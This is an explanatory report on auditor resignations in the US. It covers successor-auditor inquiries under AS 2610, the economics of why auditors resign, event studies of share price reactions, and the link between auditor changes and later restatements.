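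AS 1310 was due to take effect a year earlier, together with QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. The law firm WilmerHale's *PCAOB Delays Implementation of QC 1000 Until December 2026* (2025) explains that the board postponed both and that the older rules stayed in force in the meantime. The PCAOB amended QC 1000 in September 2026 without moving the date again, and the SEC approved the amendments on November 2, according to Bramwell's *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026).

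The new standard resembles the late-filing notice that Coulson asked for in 1988. It will spare audit firms many routine letters. The remaining letters should be more informative, because each will be a sign that a company has failed to report its auditor's departure. But SEC staff will lose most of the letters that helped them look for missing Section 10A reports, and will have to rely more on what companies file.

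### What the successor auditor can ask

US auditors, unlike those in the UK and India, have no general duty to state publicly why they left. The successor auditor can ask them in private. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2610*, a firm may bid for an audit before speaking to the previous auditor, but it should not accept the engagement until it has done so and considered the answers. It should ask why the previous auditor thinks the company changed auditors, whether that auditor disagreed with management, and whether that auditor knows anything that bears on management's integrity. It should also ask about unusual transactions, related-party dealings, and anything the previous auditor told the audit committee about fraud, illegal acts or weak controls.

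The PCAOB staff's *Audit Focus* (2025) suggests further questions for the new firm to consider, such as whether management caused long delays or restricted the previous auditor's work, and whether the company knew of illegal acts which that auditor had found but not reported to the SEC. A careful successor could therefore discover that a required report never went to the SEC.

The former auditor has a duty of confidentiality, so it generally needs the client's consent before it can answer the successor's questions. If the client refuses or limits what the former auditor may say, the successor should ask why and weigh the refusal in deciding whether to accept the engagement. A refusal is informative because a company with a clean record has good reason to let its former auditor confirm it, so a company that refuses may expect the answers to look worse than the refusal. A refusal can also have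 an innocent explanation, such as a lawsuit between the company and the former auditor. The former auditor may also hold back for its own legal reasons, but it must then state clearly that its response is limited.

These conversations protect investors only indirectly. The successor decides how much weight to give a refusal, and it may badly want the client. It must also keep what it hears confidential, even if it turns the work down. If three firms in a row heard alarming answers and declined, investors might see only that the company still had no auditor.

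The former auditor usually also lets its successor review some of its working papers, with the client's permission. The PCAOB fined Marcum Asia $100,000 over one such handover, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Marcum Asia $100,000 for Not Communicating Properly*. Gridsum, a Beijing software company, had hired Marcum Asia in June 2018 to audit three years of accounts and dismissed it before it finished. Marcum Asia gave its draft papers to the successor, Haoxin, without agreeing how Haoxin could use them. The risk is that a new auditor might rely on unfinished work, although AS 2610 makes the successor solely responsible for its own conclusions.

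A successor may also find that accounts its predecessor approved need correcting. It should then ask the client to tell the former auditor and arrange for all three to discuss the problem. If the client refuses, or the discussion does not satisfy the successor, the successor must consider whether to resign as well.

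## Why do auditors resign, and what does resigning reveal?

An auditor that resigns gives up a fee, so investors can infer that it probably expected the drawbacks of staying to outweigh the fee. But audit firms also drop clients for ordinary business reasons, so investors need to know how often a resignation reflects something the auditor has learned about the accounts.

### How strong must the suspicion be?

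Suppose an auditor makes a $1 million profit from a client but would lose $20 million in lawsuits, penalties and lost business if the accounts proved false. If *p* is the chance that they are false, staying has an expected cost of *p* × $20 million. The auditor does better to resign when *p* is above 5%, because the expected cost then exceeds the $1 million profit.

An investor who knew both amounts could infer that the auditor put the chance above 5%, but not how far above. The investor could not infer that the accounts were probably false, because an auditor might sensibly leave a client whose accounts it thought 90% likely to be fine.

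If the possible loss doubles to $40 million, the threshold falls to 2.5%. Auditors then resign more often, and each resignation is a weaker signal. The table shows the effect on 1,000 imaginary clients.

| Clients | Auditor's estimate that the accounts are false | Resigns at a 5% threshold? | Resigns at a 2.5% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1% | No | No |
| 80 | 4% | No | Yes |
| 20 | 20% | Yes | Yes |
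| **Resignations** | | 20 | 100 |
| **Average chance of false accounts after a resignation** | | 20% | 7.2% |

Investors who kept reading resignations in the old way would now be much too alarmed.

Something like this seems to have happened after the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made audit firms more wary of risky clients. Rama and Read (2006), in *Resignations by the big 4 and the market for audit services*, found that the Big Four resigned from more clients in 2003 than in 2001, and that the clients they left in 2003 were under significantly less financial stress than those they left in 2001. This fits a lower threshold for resigning but doesn't prove it, because financial stress is not the same as false accounts, and the Big Four had just taken on many of Arthur Andersen's clients and may have been dropping the ones they did not want.

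For real auditors, keeping a client usually brings in several years of fees, which raises the threshold. An auditor that resigns also remains liable for accounts it has already approved. If $8 million of the $20 million loss would fall on it anyway, resigning saves only $12 million, and the threshold rises to about 8%. Resigning might also prompt someone to look harder at those earlier audits, so an auditor that made a bad mistake in one of them may have a reason to stay.

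### Resignation as a costly signal

Economists call an act of this kind a costly signal. Michael Spence set out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the example. Employers cannot directly see how able an applicant is. If able people find a degree easier to get, a degree can identify them even if they learned nothing useful while earning it. If it were equally hard for everyone, either everyone would get one or no one would, and employers could not use it to tell applicants apart.

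Resigning fits this pattern fairly well. In the illustration, an auditor that resigns gives up $1 million. It avoids an expected loss of $200,000 if the chance that the client's accounts are false is 1%, and $4 million if the chance is 20%.

Auditor resignations differ from Spence's case in two ways. First, his students choose a degree partly because employers will see it, whereas an auditor resigns mainly to protect itself and may well prefer that investors learn nothing. Investors find out because the company must report the resignation. If anything, this makes the resignation more credible, since the auditor is not trying to persuade them. The second difference weakens the signal. Spence's employers know roughly what it takes to earn a degree, but investors do not know how much profit an audit firm makes on a client. An auditor that makes no profit on a client has a threshold of zero,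 so it might resign without suspecting anything.

Adams, Krishnan and Krishnan (2021) found in *Client influence and auditor independence revisited* that, among risky clients, auditors resigned more often from the influential ones, which pay a large share of a local audit office's fees. This held for both large and small clients. The finding complicates the argument that the lost fee is the main thing holding auditors back, since auditors would then be slowest to leave the clients that matter most to them. Jayanthi Krishnan, a coauthor, explained in the Fox School of Business' *A balancing act* that an auditor in this position can usually either give in to keep the business or resign. An auditor may worry that it will give in, or that a court would later assume it had. The possible loss from staying would then grow with the fee, and might grow faster.

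### Why not just charge more?

A theory of resignation has to explain why an auditor would leave a risky client instead of charging more. An auditor that sees a 20% chance of losing $20 million, for example, could ask for another $4 million. *A theory of auditor resignation* (Bockus and Gigler, 1998) relates the decision to audit risk, which is the risk of approving accounts that are materially wrong, and to the auditor's liability when that happens. These lead to resignation only if no fee would both cover the risk and be acceptable to the client.

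This could happen if clients know more about their own honesty than the auditor does. If the auditor raises its fee for every client it doubts, the honest ones can look for a cheaper firm, while those with something to hide have more reason to stay and pay. So the higher the fee, the less honest the clients who accept it. The argument is weaker if the auditor can settle its doubts with a few weeks of extra work, or if switching auditors is expensive for honest clients.

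Competition also limits what an auditor can charge. Morgan and Stocken (1998), in *The Effects of Business Risk on Audit Pricing*, model an auditor that learns during its first engagement how risky the client is, and must then compete on price with rival auditors that don't know this. In their model, fees do not fully cover the cost of risky clients, safe clients subsidise risky ones, and the two groups change auditors at different rates. Lei, Zhou and Wang (2020), in *Auditor-Client Disagreements, Auditor Resignations, And Audit Fees Charged By Successor Auditors*, suggest that an auditor may resign because it expects that a rival unaware of a disagreement will bid too low.

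Deng, Li and Zhou, in *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*, reach a related result for companies that put their audit out to tender. Only the existing auditor knows what the audit really costs, so an outsider is most likely to win when it has underestimated the cost, a problem economists call the winner's curse. As a result, companies that are expensive or risky to audit change auditors more often, and the new auditor is more likely to approve a favourable report. This makes a clean opinion after a switch weaker evidence of opinion shopping than it appears to be.

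These models depend on the old auditor knowing things its rivals do not. AS 2610 requires a successor to question the old auditor, which should narrow that gap if the client allows full answers. Audit firms also seem to take a resignation as a warning. *Auditor resignations and the market for audit services* (1999) compared 156 resignations with 375 dismissals and found that the Big Six, then the largest audit firms, were less likely to take over a client after a resignation than after a dismissal. Still, few theories explain auditor changes, according to Ye's review of the field, *The Theory of Auditing Economics* (2023).

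### The opinion that came before

In Siew Hong Teoh's 1992 model of auditor switches, the meaning of a switch depends on the opinion that preceded it. A company that replaces its auditor after an unfavourable opinion might be opinion shopping, or its managers might know that the company is healthier than the auditor believes and expect a new firm to see this. *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*, published a year earlier, uses a model to show how the second case could arise. If managers know more than the auditor, and the financial reports reflect only what the auditor knows, a company is more likely to replace its auditor when the managers' information is good and the auditor's is bad, so the switch could be good news. A company that switches after a clean opinion has no unfavourable opinion to escape, so investors may wonder whether it expects one next year.

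Both models describe a choice the company makes, so they fit dismissals better than resignations. They also rely heavily on managers' judgment. Managers may be wrong about their company's health, and investors cannot easily tell a confident manager from one who wants a weaker audit.

The earlier opinion probably matters after a resignation too, though this is an inference from the models. In the US, an unfavourable opinion is nearly always a going-concern warning. An auditor that gives one and then resigns has already told investors that the company may fail, so its resignation may add little to that warning. An auditor that resigns a few months after a clean opinion may have changed its mind about something.

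### Which clients do auditors leave?

Most studies compare companies whose auditors resigned with companies that dismissed their auditors. *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations* (Krishnan and Krishnan, 1997) used two comparison groups, one matched by industry and year and the other by year alone. Without matching by industry, auditors who were leaving a risky industry might appear to be leaving risky companies. Companies whose auditors resigned differed from those that dismissed them in financial distress, share price volatility, how long the auditor had served, measures of the auditor's independence, and whether the auditor had given a modified opinion, especially a going-concern warning. The paper also used an earlier model of lawsuits to score each company's litigation risk, and found that auditors were more likely to have resigned from companies with higher scores.

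Later research broadly agrees. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* reports that Ghosh and Tang (2015) found resignations to be associated with litigation risk, audit risk and business risk. Its own data link resignations to litigation risk and to bloated balance sheets, a sign that a company may have overstated its past profits.

In a larger study, *Client conservatism and auditor-client contracting*, DeFond, Lim and Zang (2016) examined 2,404 auditor changes between 2000 and 2010, excluding clients that had to leave Arthur Andersen. The auditor had resigned in 418 of them, or 17%. Resignations were more common when the client was small, had a lot of debt or little cash, or had disclosed reportable events. They were also more common when the auditor was new to the client or was not one of the largest firms.

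DeFond and colleagues focused on cautious accounting, which requires stronger evidence for recording a gain than for recording a loss. They ranked companies in ten steps from least to most cautious. Each step up reduced the chance that an auditor change was a resignation by about 2.3 percentage points on one measure of caution, and by 1.2 points on a second measure, which covered 3,117 changes. This makes sense because investors mostly sue auditors for approving accounts that look too good.

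Before resigning, an auditor can do more work, charge more for the risk, or be quicker to issue a going-concern warning, according to the same paper. DeFond and colleagues expect auditors to resign only as a last resort. If they are right, investors can infer from a resignation that the auditor either tried these other measures or thought they would not work.

Open disputes also predict resignation. Lei and colleagues took 1,761 auditor changes between 2003 and 2016 that a commercial database linked to a disagreement, and matched them with 1,761 that it did not. Auditors were more likely to have resigned where there was a disagreement, and the link was stronger for the Big Four. Given the number of cases, the database's definition of "disagreement" is probably looser than Item 304's. Although large firms rarely resign, they depend less on any one client's fee, so they may be less willing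 to give way once a dispute begins.

Sometimes the trouble is already public when an auditor resigns. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* estimates that a restatement greatly increases the odds that the auditor will then resign, especially if it involves fraud or turns a reported profit into a loss. *Earnings volatility and auditor risk assessments* (2020) finds that auditors resign more often from companies whose earnings are erratic, a pattern any investor can see in the companies' reported earnings.

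Debt, losses, restatements and going-concern warnings appear in public filings, so finding that auditors leave companies with these problems does not show that investors learn anything new from a resignation. Better tests are whether share prices fall when a resignation is announced and whether hidden problems come out later.

### Innocent reasons for resigning

An auditor may also leave a client it has no doubts about. Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, found evidence both that auditors resigned to escape the risk of lawsuits and that they resigned because they and their clients no longer suited each other. A poor fit can arise because the client has changed, for instance by shrinking, or because the audit firm now wants a different sort of client. Shu's evidence pointed to changes at the audit firm. EY's wish in 2024 to "tailor its clientele" sounds like a recent example. Investors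 may learn a lot about the audit firm's strategy from this kind of resignation, but almost nothing about the client.

Staff shortages are another innocent reason to resign. In 2004 and 2005, auditors had to start auditing many companies' internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which took a great deal of work. DeFond and colleagues note that some auditors may have resigned in those years because they could not handle the extra work.

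An auditor's financial reasons for resigning are hard to separate from its suspicions about the client. Scholz (2003), in *Auditor Resignations, Litigation Risk and Litigation Experience*, studied the computer industry from 1988 to 1995 and pointed out that some signs of a likely lawsuit are also signs of an unprofitable audit. A company with poor records and little cash is more likely to collapse and leave angry shareholders. It also takes longer to audit and may not pay its bill. If its auditor resigns, an outsider would struggle to tell which problem was the main reason, and the auditor may not have needed to work that out before resigning.

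Most auditor resignations may well be innocent. *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms' financial reporting?* (Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues, 2005) examined 109 resignations between 1994 and 1998. Only about a quarter of the announcements came with disclosure of a problem, such as a disagreement over accounting. The researchers thought the rest probably came from audit firms' routine reviews of their clients, although some of those auditors may have had undisclosed worries.

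In the earlier illustration, auditors resigned from 20 clients at the 5% threshold. Suppose auditors also resign for innocent reasons from 60 of the safest clients, the same ratio of one to three. The average chance of false accounts after a resignation then falls from 20% to just under 6%, which is still more than three times the 1.6% average for all 1,000 clients. An investor who knows only that an auditor has resigned should be somewhat more worried than before, but has no good reason to assume fraud.

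The date of a resignation helps investors tell whether the auditor left for its own business reasons or because of a problem at the client. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* separates planned departures from abrupt ones, which fall outside the usual window for changing auditors. Abrupt departures are more closely related to risks at the client and are more likely to be resignations. An audit firm that is short of staff or wants larger clients can usually finish the year's audit before it leaves, but one that no longer trusts the client's managers may not be willing to wait.

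## How do share prices respond when an auditor leaves?

On average, a company's share price falls by a few per cent when its auditor leaves in worrying circumstances, such as when the company has no successor ready or reports a serious warning from the auditor. The price hardly moves after a routine change. Studies of resignations in general are less consistent. Several found that prices fell, but others found no clear effect unless the company also disclosed a problem.

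### How an event study works

Researchers measure these reactions with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return it would probably have had anyway. Holowczak, Louton and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Market Reactions to Auditor Changes Using Variable Selection Algorithms*, used a typical design:

1. They treated the day on which a company filed its notice of the auditor change as day zero.
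2. They used 180 days of earlier prices to estimate how the share normally moved with the market. This gave two numbers: *a*, the share's usual daily drift, and *b*, how strongly it responded to the market.
3. They left a gap of 16 days after that period, which helps to keep early rumours of the departure out of the estimate.
4. For each day from three days before the filing to three days after it, they calculated the abnormal return as *R* − (*a* + *b* × *M*), where *R* is the share's return and *M* is the market's.
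5. They added up the seven daily figures to get the cumulative abnormal return.

The estimate of *b* can change the abnormal return substantially. In the earlier example, a share fell 5% on a day when the market fell 2%, and its abnormal return was −3% because it normally moves in step with the market. If it normally moved one and a half times as much as the market, its expected fall would be 3% and its abnormal return would be −2%.

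One company's abnormal return is weak evidence of how investors reacted to an auditor's departure, because its share price can move for unrelated reasons. Researchers therefore average abnormal returns over many companies and test whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. Suppose the shares of small companies typically differ by 8% from their expected return over a few days. With 50 companies, the average would have to be about 2.3% away from zero before a researcher could rule out chance with reasonable confidence, while with 800 companies, 0.6% would be enough. Some of the early studies were very small. Nichols and Smith (1983) examined 51 auditor changes and Klock (1994) examined 50. Neither found a clear reaction, but both could easily have missed a real fall of 1% or 2%.

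### Small companies, mixed news and uncertain dates

Auditors mostly resign from small companies, which are the hardest to study. Holowczak and colleagues began with 6,942 auditor changes between January 2001 and May 2018, but kept only 1,133 after excluding Arthur Andersen's former clients and companies with incomplete data on prices, accounts, audits or share ownership. The excluded companies were probably smaller and more troubled than the rest. Even when small companies remain in a sample, their shares may trade so rarely that the price takes days to reflect news.

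A filing may also report several pieces of news at once, such as the auditor's resignation, a disagreement between the auditor and the company, and weak controls. If the price then falls 4%, the event study attributes the whole fall to the filing and cannot show how much each piece of news contributed. Researchers can compare filings that contain different combinations of news, but they need a large sample to do it well.

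It is also hard to know when investors learned of the departure. Zhang (2018), in *Informed Options Trading Before Auditor Change Announcements*, found that companies filed an average of 4.33 days after deciding to change auditors. Skoda Minotti resigned as Abakan's auditor on June 22, 2015. If Abakan reported this on the last permitted day, June 26, a three-day window around the filing would start on June 25 and a seven-day window on June 23, so both would miss any reaction on the day of the resignation.

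Research on Form 8-K filings of all kinds suggests that the gap between an event and its filing matters. *The New Form 8-K Disclosures* (Lerman and Livnat, 2008) examined about 120,000 filings from 2005 and 2006. Nearly 95% met the four-day deadline, but companies filed a third of the timely mandatory reports on the last permitted day. Trading volume and price swings were unusually large both when the event happened and when the company filed.

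Different investors may react on the day of the event and the day of the filing. In *Who Pays Attention to SEC Form 8-K?*, Ben-Rephael, Da and colleagues (2021) tracked searches on Bloomberg terminals, which mostly belong to professional investors, and used Google searches to measure private investors' attention. The professionals searched most on the day of the event, and the private investors on the day of the filing. Much of the price change came before the filing. An event study of the filing day alone may therefore measure what private investors did after better-informed traders had already moved the price.

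### Do prices fall after a resignation?

Wells and Loudder (1997) studied 86 cases from 1988 to 1991 in *The Market Effects of Auditor Resignations*. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* reports that they found share prices fell after resignations but not after auditor changes in general. Shu also found a negative reaction to resignations. Griffin and Lont (2010) found that the reaction was especially large at companies that had already faced lawsuits from investors or were at higher risk of bankruptcy. Investors in those companies had more reason to worry that the auditor might have found a problem.

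In the UK, an auditor that resigns must state anything that shareholders or creditors ought to know. *The market reaction to auditor resignations* (Dunn, Hillier and Marshall, 1999) found that share prices fell on the date of the resignation letter, even though very few letters mentioned a problem. The size of the reaction depended on the size of the audit firm. Investors were evidently not reassured when a letter mentioned no problem, and they may have been right. *Resignation or Abdication* (Dunn and Stewart, 1999) examined 340 British resignations and found that almost all the auditors said there was nothing to report, so the statement did little to help investors tell good companies from bad ones.

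Beneish and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the United States. Share prices fell in the roughly one in four cases where the company also disclosed a problem. They found no effect on share prices in the other cases, and concluded that a resignation is not informative in itself.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because the unexplained group contained only about 80 companies. If their shares were as volatile as in the earlier illustration, an average fall of 1.5% would have been too small to distinguish from chance. The result is better evidence against a large fall than against a small one.

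Beneish and colleagues also found that when an auditor left one client without explanation, the share prices of its other poorly performing clients in the same industry rose. They attribute this to investors assuming that the auditor had reviewed all its risky clients at about the same time and that the ones it kept had passed. If they are right, unexplained resignations do give investors information, but some of it is about the clients the auditor kept.

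### Losing an auditor with no successor named

In a doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, Lynch (2008) separated companies that named a new auditor in the same filing from those that announced a departure and named the successor later. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* reports the results:

| What the company announced | Abnormal return on the filing day |
|---|---|
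| Auditor resigned, no successor named | −2.86% |
| Auditor declined to stand for re-election, no successor named | −2.04% |
| Company dismissed its auditor, no successor named | −1.06% |
| All departures with no successor named | −2.28% |
| Departure and successor in the same filing | No significant change |

Investors therefore responded both to how the engagement ended and to whether the company had a new auditor lined up. Shareholders lost about 1% when a company dismissed its auditor without a successor, although companies usually present dismissals as routine. Dismissing an auditor before finding another is odd, and some of these companies may have been trying to pre-empt a resignation.

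Prices recovered only slightly when the company later named its new auditor. If investors had mainly feared that the company would not find one, the news should have reversed most of the fall. The small recovery suggests that they were more worried about why the old auditor had left. But they may have expected the company to find a successor eventually and priced that in from the start.

Auditors who resign often leave before the company has a successor. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* covers 3,186 auditor changes. In 944 of them, the old auditor left and the new one arrived on different dates. The median gap was 14 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 43 days. The paper's correlation implies that the company had no immediate successor after about 60% of resignations, compared with about 21% of other changes. A study that compares resignations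 with dismissals but ignores whether a successor was in place may therefore attribute to resignation some of the effect of having no auditor.

### Warnings in the filing, and the time of year

The clearest evidence that investors look at more than how a departure is labelled comes from reportable events, the serious warnings listed in Item 304. *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* (Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan, 2003) covers 1,264 auditor changes from 1993 to 1996, of which 118 came with such a warning. The companies that disclosed one had an average abnormal return of −2.75% over three days and −5.53% over seven. The finding held after the study controlled for resignations and disagreements disclosed at the same time.

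About half of the seven-day fall came outside the middle three days, so measuring only those three would have shown an effect about half as large. Some investors may have heard the news before the company filed, or taken a few days to understand it.

Prices also responded more to warnings that the accounts or management's statements might be unreliable than to warnings about weak controls. It seems sensible that investors treated warnings about weak controls as less informative, since these are often the more ordinary problem.

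Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, also found that prices fell when companies disclosed reportable events in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They suggest that investors had stopped assuming that a resignation was bad news and had started paying attention to the reasons given. This would fit Rama and Read's evidence that the large audit firms had begun to resign from clients that were less distressed, which gave investors more reason to read the rest of the filing.

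When a company discloses little about an auditor change, investors can still look at its date. Kim, Mande and Son (2023), in *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year-end audit fieldwork*, examined auditor changes from 2003 to 2017 that happened after the financial year had ended but before the auditor had signed its report. These late changes made up about 10% of the total. They had more negative abnormal returns than changes earlier in the year, although the companies disclosed fewer problems in their filings.

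In January 2012, Suffolk Bancorp, a US bank, dismissed its auditor, Grant Thornton, while the 2011 accounts were still unsigned, and hired another firm to audit them. The bank disclosed that it had disagreed with Grant Thornton over how management calculated part of its allowance for bad loans, but said that this was not why it had dismissed the firm. Investors could see that the timing was unusual whether or not they believed that statement.

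### The weeks before and after the announcement

Most of these studies cover a few days around the filing. Choi and colleagues used a much longer window and found that share prices began to fall 60 days before companies announced a resignation and kept falling for at least 30 days afterwards. If this is right, a study of the filing day captures only part of the loss. But the resignation may not have caused the whole decline.

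Leaks could explain some of the early fall, since directors, managers and their advisers may know for weeks that an auditor is thinking of leaving. Zhang found signs that some traders learn of auditor changes early. Options can insure against a fall in a share's price, and Zhang measured how much more than usual traders paid for this protection before the announcement. The more they paid, the worse the share did when the news came out. The link was stronger for bad news, such as resignations and disagreements, and weaker where the share price had already moved. However, the sample could include only companies with traded options on their shares, and these tend to be larger than the typical company whose auditor resigns.

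Company insiders may also trade in the days between the event and the filing. Columbia Law School's *Public Company Insiders Regularly Profit by Trading on Information* describes research by Robert Jackson and colleagues, who found that insiders often traded profitably during the four business days that companies have to file a Form 8-K. The research covered many kinds of significant company news. Such trading could help explain a fall in the week before the announcement, but it is unlikely to explain one that began two months earlier.

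Bad news about the company itself is a more likely cause of most of the early decline. Losses, debts and restatements often precede a resignation, and they push share prices down as they come to light. Investors and the auditor may therefore be responding to the same trouble, with investors sometimes responding first. The fall in price may even help cause the resignation, because shareholders who have lost money are more likely to sue, and the auditor is an obvious target.

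The decline after the announcement might occur because investors are slow to grasp how bad the news is, or because they are reacting to new information. Lerman and Livnat found that prices kept drifting in the same direction for up to 90 days after some kinds of Form 8-K filing, which fits the first explanation. But during those weeks the auditor's Exhibit 16 letter may appear, the company may miss the deadline for its accounts, or it may struggle to find a new auditor, and each of these could lower the price further.

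Private investors can also temporarily push a price too far. Ben-Rephael and colleagues give the example of Range Resources, an energy company that reported a change of management in December 2011. Its shares fell 4.57% on the day of the filing and another 3.47% the next day, as private investors began searching for the company online. The second fall reversed within a few days, so a researcher who measured only those two days would have overstated the lasting effect.

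Long windows also magnify small errors in the estimate of a share's normal return. If the estimate is too high by 0.05% a day, a three-day abnormal return will be wrong by 0.15%, which hardly matters. The same error adds up to more than 4.5% over a window that runs from 60 days before an announcement to 30 days after it. Such errors are especially likely for troubled companies, because their earlier returns may be a poor guide to what investors should now expect. The finding by Choi and colleagues is good evidence that resignations tend to come in the middle of a bad period, but weaker evidence of how much damage the resignation itself does.

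### Why the studies disagree

Studies often average auditor changes that are good news with those that are bad news. A company might leave a small audit firm for a large one because it is growing, or leave a large one because it wants an easier audit. If prices rise by 2% in half the cases and fall by 2% in the other half, the average is zero even though investors reacted every time. Lerman and Livnat avoided this problem by also measuring trading volume and the size of price movements regardless of direction.

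In *The effects of audit firm rotations and retentions*, Aninat, Bustos and Riutort (2025) studied 96 Chilean companies between 2004 and 2019. Over the whole period, investors responded no differently, to a statistically significant degree, to companies that changed auditors and companies that kept them. But the results were different during two corporate scandals in Chile between 2009 and 2012. In those years, shares of companies that changed auditors did better by 0.39 percentage points a day over the two days after the announcement. In the other years, shares of companies that kept their auditor did better by 0.23 points a day. Investors seem to have valued an auditor's experience in calm times, but cared more about independence when they had just seen audits fail.

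The rules also affect how much investors can learn from an announcement. For years, an auditor in Australia needed the regulator's consent to resign, and its resignation took effect only at the annual meeting. Ferguson, Lam and Ma (2018), in *Market reactions to auditor switches under regulatory consent and market driven regimes*, found no clear share price reaction to auditor changes under that system between 2000 and 2011. They suggest that the announcements contained little news or that the news had already leaked. They found some signs of a reaction between 2015 and 2017, after Australia relaxed its rules, but only in simple comparisons that did not account for other differences between the companies.

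*Market reaction to auditor switching* (Chang, Cheng and Reichelt, 2010) reports that investors in the United States became more positive about companies moving from a Big Four auditor to a much smaller firm after regulators began inspecting audit firms and tightened the Form 8-K deadline. The researchers think companies in this later period were moving to get better service instead of a lower fee.

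Some effects of an auditor change do not show up in the share price when the change is announced, so a study of the days around the filing would miss them. *Market Response to Earnings Surprises Conditional on Reasons for an Auditor Change* examined 802 auditor changes from 1991 to 1997 and measured how share prices responded when the companies later reported unexpectedly good or bad profits. Prices moved less for each dollar of surprise after changes linked to disagreements or fees, and more after changes made to get better service. Investors apparently put less trust in the reported profits of companies that had disagreed with their auditor.

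Holowczak and colleagues tried to settle some of these disagreements by running four earlier statistical models on their own sample of 1,133 auditor changes. The models explained between 0.3% and 1% of the variation in abnormal returns. Returns were 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher after resignations than after other changes, but the difference was well within the range of chance. Given the published margins of error, returns after resignations in this sample were unlikely to be much more than one percentage point lower than after other changes, once the models had allowed for other disclosures.

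This is the best evidence against a general resignation effect, but the sample was missing many of the companies that investors might worry about most, and the models did not account for whether a successor was ready. The test also provides very little evidence about disagreements. Companies that disclosed one did worse by 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but in one of the models the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could have been a fall of more than 6% or a rise of more than 3%.

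### Average falls and famous collapses

Super Micro's shares lost about a third of their value in a day after EY resigned in 2024. A fall that large is consistent with an average of 2% or 3%, because an average does not show how the losses are spread. If 100 auditors resign, and nine of the companies lose a third of their value while the other 91 lose nothing, then the average fall is 3%, about what Lynch found for resignations with no successor named. The average would also be 3% if every company lost 3%.

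Shareholders' losses when an auditor leaves seem to be uneven. Griffin and Lont find that prices fall most at companies with past lawsuits or a high risk of bankruptcy. *Auditor Changes and Stock Price Crashes*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, finds that Big Four auditors tend to resign from clients whose shares are at high risk of a crash. Most shareholders may therefore lose little at first when an auditor resigns, but face a greater chance of a very large loss later.

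A small average fall is also roughly what a weak but real signal should produce. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 imaginary clients, a resignation raised the chance of false accounts from 1.6% to just under 6%. If false accounts would cost shareholders half of their investment, that increase of about four percentage points should lower the share price by about 2%. These figures are invented, so their closeness to Lynch's 2.28% is a coincidence, but they show that investors can price a resignation correctly without the share price falling far.

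## Do auditor departures predict restatements, lawsuits and business failure?

A company that changes its auditor is about three times as likely to announce a serious restatement within the next year as one that keeps its auditor, but more than nine in ten auditor changes are not followed by such an announcement. The evidence on lawsuits and business failure is thinner, and much of it describes how risky companies already were when their auditors left rather than what happened to them later.

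### The chance of a restatement after an auditor change

The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) found that around 3% of companies a year announced a Big R restatement, the serious kind, from 2005 to 2024. Of those companies, 29% had changed auditor in the year before the announcement, compared with 11% of companies in general in a given year.

These figures start with companies that restated and look back. An investor who has just read that an auditor has left needs to know the chance that a restatement will follow. Bayes' rule gives an estimate:

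- After an auditor change: 0.03 × 0.29 / 0.11 = 7.9%
- Without an auditor change: 0.03 × 0.71 / 0.89 = 2.4%

The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 imaginary companies.

| | Serious restatement | No serious restatement | All | Share that restate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed auditor | 87 | 1,013 | 1,100 | 7.9% |
| Kept auditor | 213 | 8,687 | 8,900 | 2.4% |
| All | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 | 3.0% |

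An investor who sold the shares of every company that changed auditor would avoid 87 restatements but would also sell shares in 1,013 companies that had none. The investor would still hold shares in 213 companies that restated, because most companies that restated had kept their auditor.

The 7.9% is approximate because the PCAOB's figures are rounded averages over 20 years, and the number of serious restatements varied a good deal in that time. Audit Analytics (2020), a data firm, counted only 85 serious restatements in 2019, the fewest on record, out of 484 in total. If only 1% of companies made a serious restatement in some year, the chance would be 2.6% after an auditor change and 0.8% without one. The first chance would still be 3.3 times the second, because that ratio depends only on the 29% and the 11%. The threefold difference is therefore more reliable than the 7.9%.

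The comparison also does not adjust for differences between companies that change auditor and those that do not. *Re-doing the audit* (Cho, Lennox and Li, 2024) finds that companies that change auditor tend to be smaller and riskier. Some of them would have had a high chance of restating even if the auditor had stayed.

### Is a resignation worse than a dismissal?

The PCAOB's figures combine resignations with dismissals. If a fifth of auditor changes were resignations, and a restatement were twice as likely after a resignation as after any other change, the 7.9% average would imply a chance of about 13% after a resignation and 6.6% after other changes. About 87% of resignations would still not be followed by a serious restatement within a year.

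The real difference may well be smaller. Cho and colleagues examined 5,299 auditor changes between 2005 and 2022 and found that in about 7.1% of them, the company later restated accounts that the old auditor had approved. They then looked separately at changes where the filing gave some reason to worry about the company, such as a resignation, a disagreement or a statement that the auditor could not rely on management. About 95% of these cases involved a resignation.

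After allowing for size, losses, earlier restatements and several other factors, the study found no clear sign that these companies were more likely to restate than others that had changed auditor. The best estimate was 14% higher odds, with a margin of error from about 13% lower to almost 50% higher. The results from this sample are therefore consistent with a modest increase in risk, but not with a doubling.

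Concerns about the former auditor predicted restatements better than concerns about the client did. The odds of a later restatement were 86% higher when the filing disclosed a concern about the auditor, such as the PCAOB revoking its registration or the SEC barring it from auditing public companies.

Terry L. Johnson, the auditor of Greenway Technologies, a small US company, resigned on May 6, 2015. Two months later the PCAOB withdrew Johnson's registration, and in September the SEC barred Johnson from practising before it for failing to follow auditing standards. Greenway then decided to have its accounts for 2012 to 2014 re-audited by the auditor it had engaged in June. Investors might reasonably have taken the resignation as a warning about Greenway, when it may have had more to do with Johnson's own troubles.

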